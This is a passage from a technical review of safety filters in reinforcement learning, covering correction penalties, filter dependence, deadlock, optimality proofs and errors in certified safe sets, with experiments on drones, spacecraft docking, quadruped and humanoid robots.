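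The usual remedy is a correction penalty, which subtracts α times the squared correction from the reward, where α is a weight the designer chooses. Without noise in the policy's proposals, any positive α would make the cap of 0.2 metres per second the best proposal. But learning algorithms explore by adding noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the reward at each step is the applied speed in metres per second minus the penalty. Counting only the immediate reward, the best average proposal is 0.18 metres per second above the cap when α = 0.1, 0.09 above when α = 1, 0.02 below when α = 10 and 0.13 below when α = 100. When the penalty is small, aiming above the cap is better because the noise then rarely slows the point, but when it is large, aiming below the cap is better because it reduces the corrections.

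### Filtered actions, correction penalties and safe resets

In 2024, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to how a simulated quadrotor learned to fly. A predictive filter corrected its actions throughout training, the reward included a penalty for corrections, and every run began from a state that the filter could certify. To find such a state, they drew states at random until the filter could plan a safe continuation from one. A state inside the limits may still fail this check, as with the car that was too close to the wall to stop.

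The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Each of the 250 steps earned up to 1 point, depending on how close the drone was to the path, so the highest possible return, or total reward, was 250. The position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so perfect tracking would break them. For comparison, other policies were trained without a filter or safe resets, and some of these received a fixed penalty for each step that broke a constraint. Each version was trained five times and tested from the same 100 certified starting states.

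| Training (weight of the penalty) | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Rate of change of the action, filter on | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty (0.1) | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty (1) | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction penalty (0.1) | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
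| Filter, correction penalty (1) | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty (10) | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty (100) | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The first row shows how unfamiliar corrections reduce a policy's return. The policy's return was 222.1 without the filter, partly because it broke the limits, and fell by a tenth when the filter prevented this. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 raised the filtered return from 200.2 to 214.1 and more than halved the rate of change of the action, from 16.4 to 7.5. A weight of 10 reduced the rate to 3.8 and lowered the return by only 3.4 points.

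Some of this improvement does not need a filter during training. The policy trained without a filter and with a violation penalty of 0.1 earned 210.3 under the filter, and its actions changed more slowly than those of the best filter-trained policy. The 3.8-point gap between their returns is small, since returns varied by about 14 points between runs. The smoother actions seem to come mostly from the penalties, because the rate of change fell steadily as either kind of penalty grew.

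Without the filter, the returns of the two policies with small correction penalties collapsed. A return of 11.2 is what a drone would earn by tracking the path perfectly for about a fifth of a second and then earning nothing. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but it varied by 50 points without the filter and 14 with it, so some unfiltered flights must have gone much worse than others. The results follow the same order as the wall calculation, although the weights are not comparable because the two rewards use different units.

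A policy can keep its return without the filter and still be unsafe. Every version broke constraints with the filter off, though less often as the penalties increased, and none did with it on. A few violations occurred during filtered training because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter's optimization problem always had a solution.

Ordinary training needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as training with filtered actions and safe resets. But each filtered step took about five times as long, so ordinary training would have reached that return in about half the time. The filter has a much clearer advantage on a real machine, where every attempt takes time and a crash can destroy the drone.

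The conditions compared in the table also differ in several ways. Safe resets improved both learning speed and final return in separate tests, so the rise from 200.2 to 214.1 is not the effect of filtering the actions alone.

### The same policies on a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more realistic simulation, with random changes to the drone's dynamics and noise in its measurements, and flew them on a real Crazyflie. Each policy made five flights with the filter on, flying the figure of eight twice in 15 seconds each time. The highest possible return was 375.

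The plain policy earned 263.5, and the filter-trained policy with a weight of 1 earned 316.1, a gain of 20 per cent, which was larger than in the simulated task. The suggested explanation is that the real filter's less accurate model of the drone made it more cautious, so the filtered system differed more from the one in which the plain policy had trained.

A policy trained without the filter but with a violation penalty of 1 did nearly as well, with a return of 311.7. It was also the smoothest of all, with a rate of change of 143.8, against 199.9 for the filter-trained policy with the highest return. Raising the correction penalty to 10 when training with the filter reduced the rate to 154.0 but lowered the return to 305.5.

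Filtering helped most during training. The plain policy broke constraints on 47.7 per cent of training steps, the policy with the violation penalty on 14.3 per cent, and the filter-trained policy with a weight of 10 on 2.7 per cent. The filter added only about 14 per cent to the time per step, because the realistic simulation was already slow. There are no reported returns for real flights with the filter off, so the collapse seen in simulation has not been confirmed on hardware.

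### How often dependence forms

Aerospace engineers often call a safety filter "run time assurance". Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether agents come to depend on the filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, learning algorithm and training set-up. They then ran each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. They called an agent dependent if its return and success rate dropped significantly without the filter.

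Agents trained behind a filter sometimes came to depend on it. One task was docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, with a switching filter that simulates its backup at every step, as Bastani's does. Agents trained with this filter and no penalty docked in 92 per cent of runs with it and 34 per cent without. A small fixed penalty for each intervention narrowed the gap but lowered the success rate under the filter, giving 73 per cent with the filter and 46 without. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well, at 89 per cent with the filter and 92 without. Even within one set-up, some of the ten agents became dependent and others did not, depending on the random seed used in training.

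Agents trained on a simpler task, keeping a pendulum upright, showed almost no dependence on the filter. The filter only had to keep the pendulum within 1 radian of vertical, and the reward was already highest at vertical. Once trained, most agents triggered the filter less than once per run. Agents probably come to depend on a filter only when the reward pushes them against the constraint.

An agent's behaviour also depends on whether its training data records the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied. Recording the applied action, so that the agent learns from the filter's better choice, failed badly with proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from what its current policy does and was also used in the drone experiments. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. In docking, they never succeeded.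 Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that such an algorithm has to record the proposed action with the result of the applied one. Algorithms that can learn from another controller's actions may record either action.

The results for two-dimensional docking, using proximal policy optimisation and a different switching filter with a predefined safe set, show how much the choice of measure matters.

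| Training | Success, filter on / off | Steps per run, filter on | Corrected steps per run, filter on | Steps in violation per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% / 47% | 451 | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 67% / 68% | 763 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% / 83% | 349 | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, intervention penalty | 88% / 89% | 710 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
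| Filter, applied action recorded | 0% / 0% | 371 | 371 | 18 |

Agents trained behind the filter without an intervention penalty docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on, so by success rate they did not depend on it. But the filter corrected them on 69 per cent of steps, and when it was off they violated the safety constraints on about two thirds of steps. The intervention penalty removed nearly all of the corrections and violations, but the agents took twice as long to dock.

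Unfamiliar corrections can sometimes help. In the first row, adding the filter to agents that had trained without it raised their success rate from 47 to 60 per cent, probably because it stopped some of them from arriving too fast.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalising violations without a filter gave the most consistent results across their study. Where the agent must stay safe during training, they recommend a filter plus an intervention penalty. They also reran published experiments after removing differences that favoured the safe methods, such as easier starting states, and almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The later drone study had a difference of this kind in its safe resets during training, but it tested every policy from the same starting states.

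### Training a policy to work without its filter

In the 2025 paper *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues aimed to train policies that would not need a filter at deployment, because running one on a humanoid robot is difficult when spare computing power is limited and the robot's estimates of its own state are noisy. During filtered training, they add a safety term with two parts to the reward. The first penalizes the policy by the amount its proposed action breaks the barrier rule. The second penalizes the filter's correction but levels off, so a huge correction is penalized little more than a large one.

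In tests of the method, a point had to cross a square world with randomly placed obstacles and reach a goal. Each figure is the share of 1,000 random worlds in which it succeeded.

| Training | Filter on at test time | Filter off at test time |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety term | – | 51.4% |
| Safety term in the reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

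When tested without the filter, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. It had collided less in training, so it had less experience of what to avoid. As in the wall model, the filter had also kept the policy from experiencing the consequences of its worst proposals.

Nearly all of the recovery from 38.7 to 92.7 per cent came from the safety term, which reached 91.9 per cent alone. The remaining difference of 0.8 points over 1,000 worlds could be chance. Filtering during training mattered more when Yang and colleagues also added random disturbances to the point's velocity. The combined method then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of worlds without its filter, against 87.6 per cent for the safety term alone. They don't report the spread across training runs, so a different random seed might have changed that gap.

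Even the best policy failed more often without its filter, in 73 of 1,000 worlds instead of 10. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy trained with both parts avoided obstacles without a filter, even when the velocity command would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations did not measure how often the robot would fail.

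A designer can also change the policy's training loss instead of its reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with a loss equal to the squared difference between the policy's average proposed action and the filtered action. The filter's correction has a closed-form expression, so the algorithm can differentiate through it and adjust the policy directly towards smaller corrections.

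They have a further reason to keep corrections small. Their filter uses a learned estimate of the robot's chance of staying upright and treats it as linear around the proposed action. This approximation gets worse as the correction grows, so a policy that needs large corrections makes the filter less reliable. Their robot fell less often than the two alternatives under action noise and external pushes. They compared complete methods with the filters running, so the result does not isolate the effect of the loss.

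### An agent that could not avoid its filter

A policy can be corrected often without having learned to rely on the filter. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer holds earn more reward because they save communication. If the filter predicts that a pendulum will tilt more than 8.6 degrees, it substitutes a backup controller's action and cuts the hold to 0.05 seconds, the shortest allowed. Each intervention also reduces the agent's reward by 100 points, at least ten times the most it can earn in one ordinary step.

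A penalty on filter corrections works only if the policy has some way to avoid them. In Haroon and colleagues' full method, the agent chose both its action and how long to hold it. It held each action for 0.396 seconds on average and never triggered the filter in tests. When they fixed the hold at 0.40 seconds and let the agent choose only the action, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps despite the penalty. The hold times were almost the same on average, but the first agent could avoid interventions by shortening a few holds.

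The backup controller was in control for about a third of the time, so Haroon and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the restricted agent as having degenerated into it. The backup accounted for 80.6 per cent of holds, but its holds lasted 0.05 seconds and the rest lasted 0.40, which is consistent with the mean of 0.118 seconds. The result comes from one training seed and one machine. The same restriction caused no interventions on a cart balancing a pole, and interventions on only 0.8 per cent of steps for a simulated drone.

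The full method's low intervention rates also depended on when training stopped. At the best point in training, the filter intervened on 0.04 per cent of steps for the cart and 1.96 per cent for the drone, averaged over three seeds. By the end, the averages were 11.6 and 12.2 per cent, with large differences between seeds. The reward for long holds had led some agents to go beyond what the filter allowed, and the penalty did not correct this.

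Low intervention rates did not fully carry over to a changed machine either. When the cart's mass was 30 per cent lower than in training, the filter intervened on 13.9 per cent of steps, though all the runs still finished safely. A policy that almost never triggers its filter in familiar conditions may still need it in others. The study also included agents trained without a filter, which did worse, but it did not remove the filter from agents trained with one, so it does not measure dependence in the sense that Hamilton and colleagues use.

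### Signs of hugging and deadlock

The five studies measure returns, success rates, corrections, changes in the action and violations, though no study measures all of these. None reports how long a trained policy stayed near the boundary or counts deadlocks, but some of their results give indirect evidence about both.

The docking experiment gives the best evidence of boundary-hugging. Its filter enforces a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002 for every metre of distance from the target. A spacecraft that starts 125 metres away, the middle of the range used, and always moves at the limit reaches the docking zone in about 311 one-second steps. The agents that trained with the filter but without a penalty took 349 steps on average, and the filter corrected 242 of them, so they must have spent most of the approach close to the speed limit. The agents with the penalty took 710 steps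 and needed about one correction, so they either stayed well below the limit or took a longer route.

Hugging this boundary would not have been enough to complete the task. At the edge of the docking zone, 20 metres from the target, the limit is 0.24 metres per second, but a spacecraft that enters faster than 0.2 metres per second counts as crashed. The agents had to learn to slow down on their own for the last part of the approach.

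Deadlock is harder to infer, because a run can fail for many reasons. Agents trained with a second algorithm, soft actor-critic, almost never docked. Those trained with the intervention penalty succeeded in 0.1 per cent of runs with the filter on and 0.4 per cent with it off, and their runs lasted on average 994 and 997 of the allowed 1,000 steps. Because they did about as badly without the filter, it was not what kept them from docking, although the filtered runs alone might have suggested deadlock.

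Most runs by the agents that learned from recorded applied actions did not end in deadlock, although the filter corrected these agents on practically every step and they never docked. The runs lasted 371 steps on average, so at most 37 per cent of them can have gone on for the full 1,000 steps. The rest ended early for some other reason, such as a crash or leaving the permitted area.

In the navigation experiments of Yang and colleagues, every deadlock counts as a failure, so the success rates of 99.0 and 98.8 per cent under the filter mean there were at most 10 and 12 deadlocks in 1,000 worlds. These limits apply to a single point agent among randomly placed obstacles, not to corridors or teams of robots.

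Filtered training should, in principle, help with deadlock. In the disc model, a policy that trains with neither a filter nor a penalty for entering the disc learns to fly straight through it, and a filter added later may stop it on the side away from the goal. If the policy trains behind the filter, runs that end in such a stop earn low reward, so training favours steering round the disc.

Training cannot remove the last stopping point, though. The ring argument still applies, because a neural network's proposals normally vary continuously with the state, and so does the action of a well-behaved barrier filter. Tests from random starting positions will almost never reveal a stopping point that is a saddle. A stable one would cause failures from a cluster of neighbouring starting positions, so researchers could look for it by recording where each failed run began and ended.

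## What the best filtered policy achieves and what it leaves out

Oh and colleagues prove that if a filter prevents every failure and otherwise interferes as little as possible, the best policy for the filtered problem, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof addresses a common worry that filtering during training lowers the performance an agent can reach.

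### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers systems that act in steps. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The safe actions A(s) in a state s are those after which the next state is certain to be in Ω. A filter φ takes the state and the proposal p and returns the applied action φ(s, p). It is perfect if two things hold in every state in Ω:

- φ(s, p) is in A(s), whatever the proposal.
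- φ(s, p) = p whenever p is already in A(s).

The definition does not specify what the filter does with an unsafe proposal. In the wall model, a filter that applies the closest safe action and the switching filter that reverses are both perfect, so the theorem applies to both.

Write J(s) for the highest expected return that a safe policy can earn from state s. It satisfies

J(s) = max over u in A(s) of { r(s, u) + γ·E[J(s′)] },

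where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the filtered problem the agent may propose anything, so its highest return satisfies

J_φ(s) = max over all p of { r(s, φ(s, p)) + γ·E[J_φ(s′)] }.

As p ranges over all proposals, φ(s, p) takes exactly the values in A(s). The first property of a perfect filter keeps it inside that set, and the second ensures that it reaches every member. Maximising over proposals is therefore the same as maximising over A(s), so J_φ and J satisfy the same equation. Because γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so J_φ equals J everywhere in Ω.

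By construction, a policy's return in the filtered problem is the return of the actions the filter applies. A policy that comes within ε of the best filtered return from every state in Ω therefore comes within ε of the best safe policy's return when it runs through the filter.

According to the theorem, the system also never leaves Ω during training if every run starts there. The theorem also states that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems converges on the filtered one, because adding a fixed filter to an ordinary problem produces another ordinary problem. Such convergence proofs exist for methods like Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, but they do not generally cover deep neural networks.

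Most real filters are stricter than a perfect one. For a barrier filter, the same steps show that the best filtered policy does only as well as the best policy that obeys the barrier rule, which may get less reward than the best safe policy. In the earlier wall example with a = 1, the point took 4 seconds to get within 5 centimetres of the wall, compared with 1.95 seconds under a perfect filter. A switching filter with a minimum dwell time is also stricter than a perfect one, because it overrides safe proposals while the backup finishes its run.

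### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on the two car tasks described earlier, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. They trained policies with two kinds of learned filter and compared them with two methods that use no filter. One used the same learning algorithm but ended each episode at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps expected violations within a set limit. They trained each method five times per task.

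The first filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and passes the action if the car stops safely. It allowed no violations in any run, over 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The second filter uses a learned estimate of safety instead of a simulation, and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

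Policies trained behind the filters matched or beat the unfiltered ones on return. On the circle task, the policies trained behind the simulating filter got clearly higher returns than all the others. On the goal task, CPO reached the same return, but only after much longer training.

These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter was perfect and the paper does not compute the best safe return. The count of zero violations also excludes the fallback's earlier training, which took 2 million simulated steps. For the second filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

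### Robots that compete

The single-agent theorem does not carry over directly to a contest, because each robot's best policy depends on what its opponent does. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to games between two robots. In the main example, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field and race to reach each other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or is at fault in a collision.

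They measure how well a policy holds up against a clever opponent by its exploitability, which is the gap between the value of the game (the result when both sides play as well as possible) and the policy's result against the opponent that does best against it. A policy with zero exploitability has no weakness that an opponent can use.

A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither robot can do better by changing only its own. They prove that if a pair is an equilibrium of the game in which both robots have perfect filters, then the same pair, run through the filters, is an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could also gain from that switch in the filtered game, because a perfect filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged. This would contradict the equilibrium of the filtered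 game.

The guarantee therefore covers only opponents that play safely, and in this theorem a safe action must keep the robot safe whatever its opponent does. A reckless opponent could also run straight at the robot and count on the filter to make the robot give way. The theorem does not rule out that such an opponent would come out ahead, even if it lost some games through collisions.

Wu and colleagues trained policies with a learned filter in place and played them in simulation against four other methods, and against the same four with the filter added only at deployment. In the second game in the table, one robot attacks and the other defends.

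| Training method | Wins, racing game | Wins with filter added | Wins, attack and defence | Wins with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Violation budget (CPO) | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Violation budget, adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

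In the racing game, adding the filter changed the other methods' win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, but Wu and colleagues state this limit without restricting it to that game. In the attack-and-defence game, the filter cut the win rate of the best unfiltered method by 22 points, and that method violated constraints about as often as before. Their explanation is that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

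The filter-trained policies had an exploitability of 0.11 in the racing game, against 0.54 to 0.75 for the others. Exploitability here is the largest net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) that any opponent in the tournament achieved against a policy. Nobody trained an opponent to beat a given policy, so the true exploitability could be higher. The tournament did include opponents without filters, which gives some evidence about reckless play. Even with the learned filter, the filter-trained robots broke a constraint in 10 per cent of racing games and 12 per cent of the other games.

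A real robot then played ten rounds in each role against a person. The filter-trained policy reached the line in seven rounds as attacker and kept the person from reaching it in seven as defender. The next best method succeeded in five and six rounds, respectively, but ten rounds are too few to tell which method is better. The CPO policy broke no constraints as a defender but never stopped the person, because it moved passively across the field.

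### Deadlock and the best policy

Deadlock does not contradict the theorem for a single agent, because the controllers that got stuck in the earlier examples were not optimal for the filtered system. Designers choose a controller like p = −x for a system without a filter. At the top of the disc, a sideways proposal lets the point escape, and the best filtered policy would make that proposal and go round the disc.

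A neural network may still fall short of the best return from some starting points. The theorem allows policies whose proposals are discontinuous, and it requires a return close to the best from every state. By the ring argument, a continuous deterministic policy cannot achieve this. Random actions avoid the problem because they break the tie at the saddle.

Stopping short of the goal can even be the best policy. Suppose an agent at the top of the disc loses reward at a rate of V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² per second and can move at up to 1 metre per second. V is 10.1 at the top and rises to 12.15 on the way round, so for the first 2.7 seconds the agent loses reward faster on the detour than it would by staying put. Oh and colleagues train their task policies with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 100 steps a second, rewards 2.7 seconds away then count for 7 per cent of their full value, and the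 agent does better by staying at the top forever. At 20 steps a second they count for 59 per cent, and going round is better.

Training may also miss an escape that the best policy would use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. Many unsafe proposals are then replaced by the same action and earn the same return, as in the wall model. The critic, the part of a learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is, comes to rate them all equally, so the policy has no direction in which to improve.

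In a simulated quadrotor example, a policy trained without a filter reached the best safe action after 50 updates. When the filter was part of the environment, the policy's proposals never entered the safe set, and even the corrected action was not the best one. The effect is strongest when the critic is accurate, since errors in the critic can accidentally restore some slope.

The flatness matters less at a single disc than in a notch. At the top of the disc, only the push into the disc has no effect, so the policy can still learn from sideways changes. In the notch between the two overlapping discs, the point stays at rest for every proposal within 42 degrees of straight down. The controller p = −x proposes 4.1 metres per second downwards there, so the point moves only if the sideways part exceeds 3.7 metres per second. If exploration adds random sideways speeds with a standard deviation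 of 1 metre per second, this happens about once in 4,500 steps, and the point usually slides back on the next step. The policy would have to learn to steer away before it reached the notch.

Penalizing the filter's corrections restores the critic's gradient. Markgraf and colleagues tested this penalty on four tasks, and with one algorithm it clearly improved returns on a pendulum and a quadrotor. It slightly lowered returns on a navigation task whose best path runs close to obstacles.

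### Boundary-hugging and chattering under perfect optimisation

Even a perfectly optimised filtered policy may hug the boundary, because the theorem compares it with the best safe policy, which may itself follow the boundary, as the shortest path round the disc does. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer policies that don't need the filter, since it compares returns only while the filter is running. In line with the training experiments, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that policies trained with a shield caused more violations when it was removed than policies trained without one.

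The best filtered policy can still chatter if the reward does not penalize chattering. Suppose the task in the wall model is to stay within 20 centimetres of the wall. With the switching filter that reverses, a controller that always proposes full speed ahead swings between 5 and 15 centimetres from the wall and earns the maximum reward. A policy that stands still at 10 centimetres earns the same reward. If the motor has only two settings, full ahead and full reverse, the best policy has to alternate between them.

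A designer can add a penalty for changes in the applied action. The reward in the theorem depends only on the current state and action, so the state must then include the previous action. The theorem then applies to the new reward, and the best filtered policy balances smoothness against the original reward according to the size of the penalty.

### When the certified set is wrong

All of this assumes that the certified set is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), which uses software to check each action against a model of the environment, states that the validity of its results depends only on the quality of the model. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for systems with many state variables, notes that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its formal result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

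How much an error matters depends on where the policy spends its time. In the disc model, suppose the filter's map puts the left side of the disc 5 centimetres too far in and the right side 5 centimetres too far out. The path round the left is then about 10 centimetres shorter, so the best filtered policy always goes left, and 2.2 metres of its 6.7-metre path lie inside the real disc. A policy that kept 10 centimetres from the mapped edge would never touch the real disc, and its path would be only 10 centimetres longer.

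The example also shows why such errors don't average out. The map overstates the safe area as often as it understates it, but only overstating it shortens the path, so an optimised policy takes the side with that error on every run. A policy that chose sides at random would encounter it half as often.

The closest experimental evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning without filters. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the result that the best policy uses its whole cost budget whenever breaking the constraint would increase reward. They then added small errors to the observations of trained policies. In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Its average cost per run rose from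 0.16 without errors to 184 with errors chosen to maximize it.

Errors chosen only to raise the car's reward did the same damage. They also raised its cost to 184, while its reward rose from 561 to 625, so the reward alone would have suggested an improvement. Training with random errors did not help against either attack. Training with deliberately harmful errors brought the cost close to zero and reduced the reward by about a tenth. On a task where the car had to circle inside a safe region, the same training reduced the reward by about 40 per cent.

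These were worst-case errors, far more damaging than ordinary sensor noise. They also affected what the policy observed, while the error in the disc example is in the filter's map. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues deliberately put an error into a certified set and tested whether training would lead a policy to it. That experiment would be easy to run in simulation.

There is also evidence that a rough model can be good enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an uncertain model and updates the shield as the agent gathers data. In most of its test environments, this shield allowed about as many violations as one built from the true model. An agent that spends time near a boundary also collects data there, so such a method may first correct the model errors that the agent meets most often.

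*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes safety guarantees for AI systems in general, built from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. The proposed model covers all relevant effects of the system and, where feasible, overestimates what could go wrong.

Before this proposal appeared, critics had questioned whether anyone could build such a model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several of their objections, including that no complete physical model links an agent's actions to their results in the world, and that engineers may not be able to define precisely where the system ends and its environment begins. An overestimate only partly answers the first objection, because a designer can widen the range only for hazards the model includes. The measurements of exposure come from robots and simulated control tasks, so they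 don't show how often a language-model agent would find gaps in the model.

### Margins and robust filters

A margin protects even a policy that hugs the boundary against any error smaller than the margin. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer sets the margin by specifying a risk threshold, such as 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds it. In a grid world, the threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from lava.

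Designers of learned filters often choose the margin by trial. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) starts from the threshold that would be right for a perfectly learned filter and raises it to make up for errors in learning. A fixed threshold can be too large where the filter is accurate and too small where it isn't.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts the test while the system runs. At each step the filter predicts how safe the proposed action is, and one step later it compares the prediction with a value calculated from the resulting state. The size of the recent errors affects when the filter switches to the backup. Because the comparison uses the filter's own definition of danger, it can reveal a wrong prediction but not a hazard the designers left out.

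### Adding progress to the specification

A margin does not prevent deadlock and can cause it, as it did with the enlarged disc. One remedy is to include progress in the specification. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) keeps the agent out of dead ends as well as dangerous states. In the earlier example of a strip that no safe controller could cross, everything on the far side is a dead end, so this kind of shield would stop the system from entering it.

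Keeping the goal reachable does not make the agent go there. The top of the disc is not a dead end, since the point could always leave, so the shield would let it stay there forever. Ruling this out takes a stronger requirement, such as a deadline. If the state includes the time remaining, a designer can count a missed deadline as a failure. The theorem then applies without change, and a perfect filter would prevent deadlock just as it prevents collisions.

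In the disc model with a top speed of 1 metre per second, the shortest path from the top of the disc to the goal takes 5.7 seconds. With 20 seconds left, a perfect filter would let the point stand still for about 14 more seconds and then force it to leave. A policy with a reason to wait would leave at the last moment, and the point would arrive late if its real top speed were a few per cent lower than modelled, so the deadline needs a margin too.

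Progress requirements also make a safety filter harder to reuse. One filter can normally serve any number of tasks, but a filter that enforces arrival depends on the goal, so each new destination needs its own certified set. A safe route may not exist from some starting points, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the system should then wait, turn back or call for help.
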